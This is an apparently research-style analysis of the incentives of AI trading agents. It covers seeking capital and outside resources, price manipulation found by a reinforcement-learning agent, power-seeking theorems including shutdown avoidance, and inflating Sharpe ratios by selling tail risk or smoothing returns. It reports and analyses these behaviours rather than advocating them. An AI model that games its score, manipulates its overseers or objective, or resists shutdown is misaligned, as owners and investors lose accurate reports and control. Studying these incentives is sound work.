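A score that ignores portfolio size still leaves a reason to grow if returns depend on size. Most of the calculations so far assumed that a strategy earns the same percentage on $1,000 as on $1 billion. In real markets, fixed costs use up the profits of very small accounts, and the trades of very large accounts move prices against them. An agent scored on percentage return therefore has a reason to gain capital up to a certain size and to shed it beyond that. A Sharpe maximizer has a best size for its positions but usually no reason to turn capital away. Neither score discourages the agent from collecting resources outside the portfolio, such as computing power.

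### Tracing the path from capital to the score

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a method for checking whether an agent has a reason to influence something. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects among the agent's decision, its score, and other relevant variables.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means to a better score. To test for this, we set X to the value it would have taken under some other decision, but leave the agent's real decision in place everywhere else. The incentive exists if this changes the expected score under every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score.

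For a trading agent scored on its returns, the path would be

today's trades → tomorrow's capital → tomorrow's return → score.

If returns do not depend on capital, the arrow from capital to return disappears, and the incentive disappears with it.

A path through a variable in the diagram allows an incentive to change that variable but does not guarantee one. Suppose the designer draws the same agent's diagram in dollars, with an arrow from capital to profit and arrows from both to the score. A path now runs through capital even when returns do not depend on its amount. But doubling the capital also doubles the profit, and the score depends on profit divided by capital, so it stays the same. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is or whether it is to increase or decrease the variable.

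The method does not cover side effects either. A good trader gets richer even if its capital does nothing for its score.

Everitt and colleagues also show how a designer can cut a path. A program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks has a reason to make users' opinions more predictable. The designer could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. Similarly, a designer could score a trading agent's decisions on an imaginary account that always holds $1 million. The real account could then grow or shrink without affecting the score, much as when a simulation resets the capital. But the agent would also ignore the extra costs of trading a real account larger than $1 million.

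### Small accounts

Fixed costs are probably the most common reason for a small fund to want more capital. A data subscription that costs $100,000 a year takes 10% of a $1 million account but only 0.1% of a $100 million account. This fits Sharpe's finding that larger mutual funds had higher Sharpe ratios mainly because their costs were lower.

Minimum trade sizes have a similar effect, particularly when combined with margin, the money a broker requires as security. Suppose a futures contract requires $10,000 of margin, and its price will fall by $3,000 before it rises by $10,000. An agent with $12,000 buys one contract. After the fall it has $9,000, so the broker closes the position and the agent misses the gain. An agent with $15,000 would have kept the contract.

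An agent with $1.2 million would have the same problem if it bought 100 contracts. But it could buy 80, which require only $800,000, and still have $960,000 after the fall. The small agent cannot buy eight tenths of a contract. When an agent can choose positions of any size, it can protect itself from losses by trading less, and a larger account gives it no advantage. It may still want a deposit when it already holds a losing position, because the extra cash would keep the broker from closing that position.

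### Large accounts

Market impact is the main disadvantage of a large account. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* describes an empirical rule called the square-root law. A large order moves the price by about

Y × σ × √(Q/V),

where Q is the size of the order, V is the average daily trading volume, σ is the daily volatility, and Y is a number between about 0.5 and 1. If Y is 1 and the volatility is 2%, an order for 1% of the daily volume moves the price by 0.2%, and an order for 4% moves it by 0.4%. A fund that quadruples in size and makes the same trades therefore pays about twice as much impact on each dollar it trades.

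*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) uses diminishing returns to explain why funds that have done well usually fail to keep beating the market. In its model, investors send money to successful managers, and the extra money lowers the return on each dollar until the fund is no better than an index. Skilled managers end up with bigger funds, but their investors do not get better returns.

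The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021) point out in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance* that many researchers have concluded from the same pattern that high past returns are mostly luck. Farnsworth (2025) argues in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that Berk and Green's model handles departures from the best fund size incorrectly, and proposes an alternative.

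Some hedge funds return money to their clients. Fortune (2023) reported that Citadel planned to return about $7 billion after profits raised its assets to $63 billion, and explained that managers sometimes do this to keep a fund from outgrowing its profitable investments. According to Hedgeweek, Citadel later let clients choose whether to withdraw a year's profits, and most left their money in. The next year it went back to returning profits. These decisions suggest that size can hurt returns, but they don't show that Citadel is indifferent to size, since the 2023 payment still left it with about $56 billion.

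A fund's returns may also fall when its rivals grow, because they compete for the same opportunities. An agent scored on those returns could then benefit from keeping rivals small, even if it had no use for more capital of its own.

### A worked example

Suppose a strategy's annual return depends on the capital K, in millions of dollars:

net return = 10% − 0.5% × √K − 0.1/K.

The term with the square root is market impact, and the last term is a fixed cost of $100,000 a year. The return is highest where a little more capital would raise the impact cost exactly as much as it lowered the fixed cost per dollar:

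0.0025/√K = 0.1/K², so K^(3/2) = 40 and K ≈ 11.7.

The profit is K times the return, or 0.1K − 0.005K^(3/2) − 0.1. It is highest where

0.1 = 0.0075√K, so K ≈ 178.

| Capital | Net return | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | −0.5% | −$5,000 |
| $2 million | 4.3% | $86,000 |
| $12 million | 7.4% | $892,000 |
| $50 million | 6.3% | $3.1 million |
| $178 million | 3.3% | $5.8 million |
| $400 million | 0.0% | −$100,000 |

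An agent that maximizes its percentage return wants about $12 million in capital, and an agent that maximizes profit wants about $178 million. Below $12 million, both want more, so a designer who saw an agent with $2 million seeking deposits could not tell from that which objective it had.

Above $12 million, the return maximizer would score higher if its owner withdrew money, but it would not lose money on purpose. At $50 million, losing 1% of the account immediately lowers return by one percentage point and raises later returns by only about 0.016 points a year, so the loss would take more than 60 years to make up. If the owner never withdraws anything, an agent rewarded with log returns will therefore keep growing the account well past $12 million.

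The owner may not want such a small fund. If the owner can earn 5% on other investments, the fund adds the most value at about $44 million, where its profit exceeds what the same money would earn elsewhere by $640,000 a year. At $12 million the difference is only about $290,000. If outside investors could deposit freely, they would keep adding money until the fund's return fell to 5%, at about $96 million, as in Berk and Green's model.

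The best size can also change if the agent can buy better tools. Suppose that $1 million a year of data and computing would raise the first term of the formula from 10% to 15%. Buying them would reduce a $12 million fund's return to 4.1%. The purchase pays for itself in funds above $20 million, and the highest return becomes 9.3%, at about $58 million. So an agent that seems to have all the capital it wants may start looking for more when a new technology becomes available.

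### Why a Sharpe maximizer can keep the surplus

The Sharpe ratio can also favor a smaller fund, but because of the size of its positions. Suppose Treasury bills pay nothing, so returns equal excess returns, and the strategy's volatility is 10% at any size. The Sharpe ratio is 0.74 with $12 million invested and 0.33 with $178 million.

If the agent has $50 million and invests only $12 million, keeping the rest in Treasury bills, its average return falls to 1.8% and its volatility to 2.4%, but its Sharpe ratio is still 0.74. The return maximizer would lower its score by leaving money idle like this.

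The Sharpe ratio depends only on dollar profits and their risk, so a Sharpe maximizer has no reason to return excess capital. It might want more capital if it has too little, but if it can borrow at the riskless rate, it can reach the best position size without raising more.

### Profiting from moving prices

Market impact is usually a cost, but under some conditions a trader can profit from it. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) considers a trader who has no opinion about where prices are going and cares only about the Sharpe ratio of trading profits. The trader makes round trips, which are series of purchases and sales that end with no position. A round trip with a positive expected profit is called a price manipulation. If the trader can make both the expected profit and the Sharpe ratio as large as desired, the opportunity is called a quasi-arbitrage.

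In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, a share starts at $10. In the first two periods, each share the trader buys raises the price by $1, but in the third period the trader can sell without moving it. The trader buys q shares at 10 + q dollars, buys q more at 10 + 2q, and sells all 2q at 10 + 2q. The expected profit is

2q(10 + 2q) − q(10 + q) − q(10 + 2q) = q².

News and other people's orders also move the price, and this risk grows in proportion to q. If the standard deviation of the profit is 5q dollars, the results are:

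| Shares in each purchase | Cash needed | Expected profit | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23 | $1 | $5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | $500 | $100 | $50 | 2 |
| 100 | $32,000 | $10,000 | $500 | 20 |

For large trades, quadrupling the cash roughly doubles the Sharpe ratio. In this market, an agent scored on a measure that ignores size would still have a reason to get as much capital as it could.

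The example works because the market becomes easier to trade in just before the sale. Huberman and Stanzl prove that when impact is the same in every period, the permanent part of the impact must be proportional to the size of the trade, or a quasi-arbitrage will be possible. For instance, if a large order moves the price by less per share than small orders do, a trader can push the price up with many small buy orders and then sell in a few large blocks. The temporary part, which disappears after the trade, can take many other forms.

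Huberman and Stanzl use this result to show which price rules a market could sustain, not to claim that real traders can earn unlimited Sharpe ratios. A market model can rule out price manipulation even if it follows the square-root law, which seems to conflict with their condition because large orders move prices by less per share. *A Fully Consistent, Minimal Model for Non-Linear Market Impact* (Donier, Bonart and colleagues, 2014) builds such a model and proves that it does not allow manipulation. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) likewise proves that round trips cannot make an expected profit in its model, at least when costs are measured in log prices. However, *Optimal attacks* shows that a market can meet Huberman and Stanzl's condition and still be open to manipulation if some investors follow rules that force them to trade when the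 price reaches certain levels.

A learning agent can find such a strategy by trial and error. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes a simulated market where large orders had much less permanent impact per share than small ones. An agent trained for 500 episodes of 21 steps, without being told how impact worked, learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the end. The reward formula favored buying at each step. When the researchers reversed the formula's sign, the agent sold first.

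At medium price volatility, the agent made a profit and did better than a conventional program that knew the form of the impact but had to estimate its strength from data. At low volatility, the conventional program did better. At a volatility based on Microsoft shares, neither the agent nor the best strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market made a statistically significant profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues limited the size of each trade and did not give the agent a budget, so the experiment does not show whether it would have sought capital for larger manipulations.

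### Training with and without realistic impact

*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* compares agents trained under two cost rules. One charges 0.1% of every trade. The other charges an impact cost that grows with the square of the trade's size, so doubling a trade doubles the impact cost per dollar. The agents traded NASDAQ 100 stocks, and those in the main environment received a reward based on the differential Sharpe ratio. The table gives results on data outside the training period for PPO and for TD3, a later variant of DDPG. "Tuned" means the researchers searched for good training settings.

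| Agent | Return, flat cost | Return, realistic impact | Sharpe ratio, flat cost | Sharpe ratio, realistic impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, tuned | 34% | 25% | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| TD3, tuned | 24% | 30% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| TD3, not tuned | 22% | 18% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The effect on trading was clearest for the untuned TD3 agent, which traded 19% of its portfolio a day under the flat charge and paid about $200,000 a day in costs. Under realistic impact, it traded 1% a day and paid $8,000. The tuned PPO agent's costs fell by 55% and its volatility fell from 19% to 15%, which is why its Sharpe ratio hardly changed even though it earned less.

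The effect on performance was less consistent. In an environment that allowed borrowing, realistic impact raised one agent's Sharpe ratio from −2.1 to 0.3 and lowered another's from −0.5 to −1.2.

These agents learned to trade less when large trades cost more, but the study varied the cost rule and not the amount of capital, so it doesn't show what account size they would prefer. The agents could observe their holdings relative to each stock's trading volume, which gave them some of the information needed to behave differently at different account sizes. A follow-up could train them with $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion in capital, and let them refuse deposits.

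### Formal arguments about power

Tarsney asks when an agent would want more power if we knew nothing about its final goals. He imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility and draws its goals at random, in a way that favors no outcome in advance and rules out no set of preferences. He measures the agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He then compares two situations in four ways:

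| What the more powerful situation offers | How likely the random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some new ones | More likely than not |
| Every lottery the other offers, with new ones on all sides | Almost certain |
| The same as the first row, after swapping some outcomes for others | At least as likely as not |
| The same as the second row, after swapping some outcomes for others | More likely than not |

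Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might satisfy the second condition, though he says this involves quite a bit of idealization. In the worked example, extra capital helps until the account reaches $12 million. Beyond that, the Sharpe maximizer gains nothing from its new options but keeps all its old ones, because it can leave the surplus in Treasury bills. The return maximizer loses its best option unless its owner will take the surplus back.

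Real choices rarely fit any of the four conditions, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants protection from the worst ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make a few excellent outcomes more likely. To predict whether a trading agent will choose more capital or more computing power, we need to know how it is scored. Tarsney thinks the argument works better for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal.

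Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful to the agent. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that showing that AI agents threaten humanity requires showing that they would seek power to a catastrophic degree, and that the theorems fall far short of showing this.

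One argument that Thorstad disputes comes from Turner and colleagues, who prove that under most reward functions an agent does better by keeping its options open. They infer that it will tend to avoid being shut down, since shutdown leaves it with only one possible state. Thorstad replies that a designer could replace shutdown with a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, such as states in which it counts sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose to enter that network. So either a simple change removes the threat, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

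He also complains that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow shows how much such assumptions matter. When he draws an agent's desires at random, he finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, but no bias towards acquiring resources.

These objections are strongest against predictions about agents with unknown goals. With a trading agent, we know the score and something about the market, so we can trace how capital affects the score without counting possible goals. In the worked example, the reasons to gain capital come from a fixed cost and the price of data, and they would remain even if every general theorem about power failed.

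### Resources outside the portfolio

A percentage return divides profit by the capital in the portfolio, but not by the computing power or information the agent used. So when these resources raise returns, the denominator does not grow to offset the gain.

Information is a good example. Tarsney points out that free information never leaves an agent with fewer options, because the agent can ignore it. Suppose each new source of data gives a Sharpe maximizer another independent strategy with a ratio of 0.5. If it takes the same amount of risk in each of n such strategies, its average profit grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation in proportion to √n, so its overall ratio is 0.5 × √n. Four sources give a ratio of 1 and sixteen give a ratio of 2. However many sources it already has, another one raises the score, though by less than the one before.

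Whether the agent would acquire these resources depends on what it would have to give up for them. Gallow makes this point about wealth. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. An agent that pays for its data out of the portfolio will stop buying when the next source costs more than it adds, but it has less reason to stop if someone else pays.

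Influence over the rules could be worth even more. An agent might raise its score by persuading an exchange to lower its fees, or by persuading its owner to calculate returns differently. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that an advanced system might manipulate its own objective or the person overseeing it. They describe this as an instrumental control incentive.

Each of these paths has to start with an action the agent can take. An agent that can only choose portfolio weights cannot rent computers or lobby an exchange, even if that would raise its score. A language model with internet access and a budget might be able to do both.

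The designer could also subtract the cost of the agent's computing power from the portfolio's profits. This would discourage waste, but it would also create another fixed cost, and so another reason to want a bigger portfolio. A $1 million computing bill is more than 8% of a $12 million account but less than 0.6% of a $178 million account.

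## How does selling tail risk raise the Sharpe ratio without skill?

Selling tail risk can raise an agent's Sharpe ratio without improving its trading, whereas better data and more computing power can raise the ratio by making the agent a better trader. An agent sells tail risk when it takes steady small payments for bearing rare large losses, as an insurer does. The true Sharpe ratio of such a position may be little or no higher than that of an ordinary investment. But the ratio measured over a period without a large loss can be enormous, so an agent trained or judged on that period has a strong reason to take the position.

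### Options as insurance

The usual way to sell tail risk is to sell options. An option gives its buyer the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price, up to a certain date. The buyer pays the seller a premium for this right.

Suppose a stock index stands at 100, and an agent sells a put with a strike price of 90 for $1. If the index ends above 90, the put expires worthless and the agent keeps the dollar. If the index falls to 70, the agent has to pay the buyer $90 for something worth $70, and loses $19 after the premium. Investors buy puts like this, with strike prices well below the market, as insurance against a crash.

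Selling calls can create the same risk. An agent that owns a share and sells a call on it collects a premium, gives up any gain above the strike price and keeps all the losses. Apart from interest, this position has the same payoff as holding cash and selling a put.

### A record without a crash

Suppose an agent sells insurance that earns 0.5% of its capital each month. Each month there is a 1% chance of a crash, in which the agent loses 49.5% instead. The riskless rate is zero. The average return is

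0.99 × 0.5% − 0.01 × 49.5% = 0,

so the true Sharpe ratio is zero. The true standard deviation is about 5% a month. But if no crash happens, every return in the record is 0.5%, the measured standard deviation is zero, and the measured ratio has no upper limit. Over five years the possibilities are:

| Crashes in 60 months | Probability | Measured monthly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | Unlimited |
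| One | 33% | −0.05 |
| Two | 10% | −0.13 |
| Three or more | 2% | −0.18 or lower |

A crash lowers the score surprisingly little, because it raises the standard deviation as well as lowering the average return. If small fluctuations gave the calm months a standard deviation of 0.5%, a record with no crash would have a ratio of 1 a month, or about 3.5 a year. The average score over all possible records would then be about 0.5 a month, even though the strategy's true ratio is zero. An agent scored on its measured ratio at the end of each five-year episode could therefore learn to sell this insurance even if crashes occurred in training at their true frequency.

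Longer records improve estimates of how likely rare events are, but slowly. For an event that happens in 5% of years, estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data (Lo 2001, *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*).

### How much the true ratio rises

An investor who knew the true odds would see a much smaller improvement. Goetzmann and colleagues calculate this improvement for the stock index discussed earlier. They assume that options trade at the prices given by the Black-Scholes formula, the standard way to value an option from the volatility of the underlying asset.

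| Position, for each unit of the index held | True annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| No options | 0.631 |
| Sell 0.84 calls with a strike price 1% above the starting level | 0.731 |
| Sell 0.77 calls with a strike price 12% above and 2.58 puts with a strike price 12% below | 0.743 |
| Best possible payoff based on the index | 0.748 |

Selling 5.36 puts at the first strike price also gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.731, because that position differs from the one with calls only in its leverage. The exact strike price is not very important, since the ratio is still about 0.7 with a single call struck 5% above or below the market price.

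The improvement also depends on how often returns are measured. Over a year, the best payoff has a Sharpe ratio 18.6% higher than the index's, but over a month the advantage is only 1.4%. Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, likewise find that options at Black-Scholes prices improve the Sharpe ratio only slightly. Showing a statistically significant advantage over the index would take thousands of monthly returns. The improvement is larger if buyers pay more for options than the index's actual volatility justifies.

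Buyers seem to have done so for long periods. Santa-Clara and Saretto (2004), in *Option Strategies*, measured the results of trading options on S&P 500 futures from 1985 to 2001, a period that includes the 1987 crash. The option returns in this table are percentages of the value of the options sold, and each option had about 45 days to run.

| Position | Average monthly return | Monthly Sharpe ratio |
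|---|---|---|
| Holding the futures | 0.8% | 0.19 |
| Selling puts 10% below the market price | 59.1% | 0.36 |
| Selling puts 10% below and calls 10% above | 52.7% | 0.55 |

In the worst month, the seller of puts lost about 20 times the value of the options sold. Even so, Santa-Clara and Saretto calculate that an investor would have stayed away from these trades only if crashes had been two or three times as common as in their data. Part of the high Sharpe ratio may therefore have been a real reward for bearing a risk that other investors paid too much to avoid.

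That reward was hard to collect because brokers demand more margin from option sellers as losses grow. Once Santa-Clara and Saretto accounted for these margin calls, the Sharpe ratios of some of the best strategies became negative.

### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo invented a hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how good such a strategy can look. He calculated its results from actual market prices from 1992 to 1999. The fund started with $10 million and, without forecasting the market, sold S&P 500 puts every month with strike prices about 7% below the index and at most three months to expiry.

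| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The fund's Sharpe ratio was nearly double the index's, a much larger improvement than the roughly 0.1 that Goetzmann and colleagues calculated. The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, after Russia defaulted on its debt, but it gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November and ended the year up 87%.

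The fund never went through a one-day fall of 20% like the one in October 1987. In December 1991 it sold 2,300 puts with a strike price of 360, when the index was at 387. If the index had been 20% lower when those puts expired, the fund would have lost about $10.5 million after counting the premiums, which was more than all its capital. On his blog Econbrowser, the economist James Hamilton points out that anyone who follows this strategy for long enough will eventually lose everything.

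Forbidding options would not prevent this, because an agent can create nearly the same payoff by trading shares. Lo's second imaginary fund does this by buying more of a stock as its price falls and selling as it rises. When one stock drops from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund raises its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. An investor who saw these trades might think the manager was looking for bargains. The Sharpe maximizer in the four-quarter example, which bought more stock after every loss, was selling tail risk in a similar way.

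### Copying a skilled manager's record

A manager with no skill can use options to copy almost any good record, at least for a while. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) gives the example of a manager named Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds by 10 percentage points a year.

Oz picks an event with a 10% chance of happening during the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He sells contracts that each pay $1 million if it happens, at the fair price of $100,000. He keeps enough cash to pay on every contract, so the number he can sell, c, satisfies

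c = 100 + 0.1c, which gives c ≈ 111.

Oz puts the $111 million in Treasury bills that yield 4%. There is a 90% chance that the event does not happen, in which case the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. Otherwise he pays out $111 million, which leaves his investors with about $4.5 million.

Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%, which leaves his investors with 11.2% in a good year. The chance of five good years in a row is 59%. His expected fees over the five years are more than $19 million, although he cannot predict anything.

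Foster and Young prove a general version of this result. Suppose a skilled manager multiplies a fund by x in a year, relative to some benchmark such as a stock index. An unskilled manager with w dollars sells contracts that each pay $1 with probability 1 − 1/x. To cover them all, the manager needs

c = w + c(1 − 1/x), so c = xw.

With probability 1/x, the contracts expire worthless and the fund has xw dollars, the same as the skilled manager's fund. Otherwise it has nothing. The expected value is (1/x) × xw = w, so the trade adds no expected wealth relative to the benchmark. The chance of matching the skilled manager's record over several years is one divided by the product of the yearly multiples. A manager who wants to appear to beat the benchmark by 10% a year has a 62% chance of doing so for five years and a 39% chance for ten.

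The theorem is about managers' fees, but it also applies to performance scores. Until the crash, the copy has the same returns as the original, so it has the same Sharpe ratio and the same score on any other measure computed from returns. The updated *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) finds that delaying bonuses, making managers invest their own money and penalizing poor results are not enough to separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. It concludes that skilled managers need something other than a track record to prove their skill.

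### Sixty calm months and a crash

The insurance that earns 0.5% a month also illustrates what the differential Sharpe ratio rewards. Suppose an agent's ordinary strategy has returned an average of 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 2%, so its running ratio is 0.25. The agent then switches to selling the insurance. The number η, which sets how quickly older returns lose weight in the running averages, is 0.05, so a return from 20 months ago counts for about 36% as much as the latest one.

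Suppose an agent sells insurance for 60 calm months, and a crash comes in month 61. Its reward each month is D = z − S(z² − 1)/2, where S is the running Sharpe ratio and z is the distance of the latest return from the running average, in standard deviations. In the calm months each premium equals the running average, so z is zero and the reward is S/2. The running variance shrinks by 5% every month, which makes S grow.

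| Month | Return | Running ratio before the return | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.5% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 36 | 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0.5% | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| 61 | −49.5% | 1.16 | −8,017 |
| 62 | 0.5% | −0.18 | 0.14 |

Before the crash, the training algorithm receives only positive rewards, which total 17.6. The rewards more than quadruple over the five years even though the agent earns the same amount every month.

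The agent's penalty for the crash is then about 8,000, because the crash is 116 standard deviations below the average and the penalty grows with the square of that distance. This greatly exaggerates the fall in the running ratio, because the formula is accurate only when each return changes the averages slightly. The ratio falls from 1.16 to −0.18, and dividing that change by η to put it on the same scale as the reward gives about −27.

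If the training data contain enough crashes, this exaggeration helps the designer, because a 1% chance of losing 8,000 far outweighs a premium worth 0.6. But rewards of that size can make training unstable, so designers often clip extreme values. If they set a floor of −10, the total reward from the 60 calm months would outweigh the penalty for the crash. Using the actual change in the ratio as the reward would also weaken the deterrent. In month 61, the reward would be about 0.6 for a premium and −27 for a crash, so even with the correct odds of a crash, the expected reward for selling insurance would be positive.

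Selling insurance earns a positive reward again in month 62. The running average return takes 32 calm months to become positive, and until then the formula favors a wider spread of returns. The agent therefore has an incentive to take more risk just after losing half its capital.

Any reward can mislead an agent if its training data contain no crash. An agent rewarded with log returns would also treat the premiums as riskless income. But if it could instead earn an average of 1% a month from volatile shares, it would probably choose the shares, whereas an agent rewarded for its Sharpe ratio would prefer the steady 0.5% from the premiums.

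### Have trained agents learned to do this?

The closest research is on hedging. A bank that has sold a call can protect itself by owning some of the shares. In delta hedging, the conventional method, it holds just enough shares to cancel the effect of small price changes. Deep hedging instead trains a neural network to choose how many to hold. Researchers have asked whether the learned hedges only reduce risk or also include bets that the risk measure doesn't penalize.

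François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, trained networks on 400,000 simulated price paths to hedge a call on a $100 share over 63 trading days. Each network minimized conditional value at risk (CVaR). At a level of 95%, CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. At a level of 1%, it is the average over the worst 99%, so most gains reduce it.

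They then subtracted the delta hedge from each network's positions to see what else the network was doing. The table shows the results of these extra trades on 100,000 new price paths. A negative risk means the extra trades are safer than doing nothing, according to the measure. The last column compares the network's full positions with those of the delta hedge.

| CVaR level | Average profit from extra trades | Risk of extra trades | Rank correlation with delta hedge |
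|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.37 | −1.31 | −0.27 |
| 20% | $1.37 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 50% | $1.37 | 0.07 | −0.27 |
| 85% | −$0.04 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| 95% | −$0.37 | 2.12 | 0.97 |

At levels of 50% and below, the networks mostly speculated instead of hedging. Their extra trades made high average profits but carried a substantial chance of extreme losses (a fat left tail). At 85% and above, the networks behaved like improved delta hedgers.

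This shows that a trained agent will take on extreme losses if its risk measure gives them too little weight. It doesn't establish that a Sharpe-trained agent would sell insurance, because the measure was CVaR and the networks could trade only the share and cash. CVaR at the 1% level is close to a plain average, so it is not surprising that a network minimizing it pursued profit. The nearly identical profits at the lower levels suggest that these networks bought as many shares as their borrowing limit allowed.

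Other studies of hedging have mixed results. *Deep Hedging* (2021) considers an agent with exponential utility, another way to model risk aversion, in a market without trading costs. The agent's best strategy combines a true hedge with profit-seeking trades unrelated to the hedge. But *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025), which let its agents trade options, looked for profit-seeking trades of the kind François and colleagues describe and found none under any of the risk measures it tested.

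Two studies trained networks directly on the Sharpe ratio and let them buy or sell options. In one of them, *Deep Learning for Options Trading*, Tan, Roberts and Zohren (2024) used options on large American companies from 2010 to 2023. Their networks traded straddles, each of which combines a call and a put with the same strike price. The buyer profits if the stock price moves far in either direction, and the seller profits if it moves little. The median straddle lost 16% in a month while the average gained 1.4%, so sellers usually made money but sometimes lost heavily.

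The networks could therefore sell tail risk, but the results do not suggest that this was their main strategy. The best network had a Sharpe ratio of 1.33, compared with 0.70 for always buying straddles. It had more gains than losses, and its average gain was about 21% larger than its average loss, whereas a seller of tail risk typically has many small gains and a few much larger losses. However, the networks briefly lost money in the market fall of early 2020, when buyers of straddles made large profits, so they may have been selling then.

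*Taming the Greeks* (Tan, Roberts and Zohren, 2026), a later study of options on Nasdaq 100 companies, found that a network trained only on the Sharpe ratio took a risk its designers had not intended. The straddles started out neutral between rising and falling share prices, but the network's positions were persistently tilted towards rising prices. Its Sharpe ratio on new data was 2.13. When the researchers penalised this tilt, the best network had less than half the tilt and a ratio of 2.34.

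The penalty measured the tilt relative to the size of the positions. If it had depended on the total size of the tilt, the network could have reduced the penalty by shrinking every position, which would not lower a leverage-invariant score.

None of these experiments showed an agent trained on the Sharpe ratio selling tail risk. The incentive is clear from the mathematics, and a network that can trade options or adjust its shareholdings could act on it. A direct test would be to train agents on calm years, let them sell puts, and count how many they sell.

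### Two funds that failed

Human managers have sold tail risk, sometimes while advertising their Sharpe ratios. Goetzmann and colleagues describe Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of having the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. Its strategy appears to have included selling puts on American stock indices. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report they cite, its manager promised profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

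The trader Victor Niederhoffer also sold puts on the S&P 500. When the market fell sharply on October 27, 1997, his funds could not meet their margin requirements, and their investors appeared to have lost everything. In a letter to them, which Santa-Clara and Saretto reproduce, he wrote, "We were successful for a long time." He added that the funds might have survived if they could have delayed selling for one more day.

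A larger cash reserve might have bought Niederhoffer that day, but so might selling fewer puts.

### What it does to the account

Selling fairly priced insurance raises the measured Sharpe ratio without making the agent richer on average. In the invented example, an agent that starts with $1 million still has an expected $1 million after five years. It has a 55% chance of finishing with $1.35 million, but a single crash would leave it with about $680,000. The typical result gets worse over longer periods because one crash loses more than eleven years of premiums. After 50 years, the median account would be down to about $320,000.

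An agent that maximized log growth and knew the odds would refuse to sell this insurance, but one that pursued a high measured Sharpe ratio might sell it. In this case, ignoring size weakens the incentive to grow capital, but only by encouraging the agent to gamble with that capital. If buyers overpay for insurance, as they may have done in Santa-Clara and Saretto's data, selling a moderate amount can raise both the Sharpe ratio and expected wealth.

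Selling tail risk can also attract outside capital. Lo warns that institutions which divide their money according to measured risk may give unusually large amounts to funds like Capital Decimation Partners, whose standard deviations tend to look low for as long as the strategy works. If an agent's owners divided their money this way, the agent could control much more of it just before a crash. If the agent also kept a share of the profits, as Oz does, it could end up richer even when the fund lost everything.

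## How do smoothed returns raise the Sharpe ratio?

Return smoothing spreads each gain or loss over several reporting periods, so the reported returns vary less than the true ones. The average stays the same and the standard deviation falls, so the Sharpe ratio rises even though the agent has earned nothing extra. Selling tail risk is different because the true returns are steady until a crash comes. Hedge funds and private equity funds often report smooth returns, probably more often because their assets rarely trade than because of cheating. A trading agent could smooth its returns only if it had some influence over how its account was valued.

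### Reported returns as a weighted average

The standard model comes from Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge-Fund Returns*. Write R(t) for a fund's true return in month t. The fund reports

θ0 R(t) + θ1 R(t−1) + … + θk R(t−k),

where each weight θ is between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to one. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a true loss of 10% appears in the record as a loss of 5% in the month it happens, 3% in the next month and 2% in the month after. Because the weights add up to one, the whole loss gets into the record eventually.

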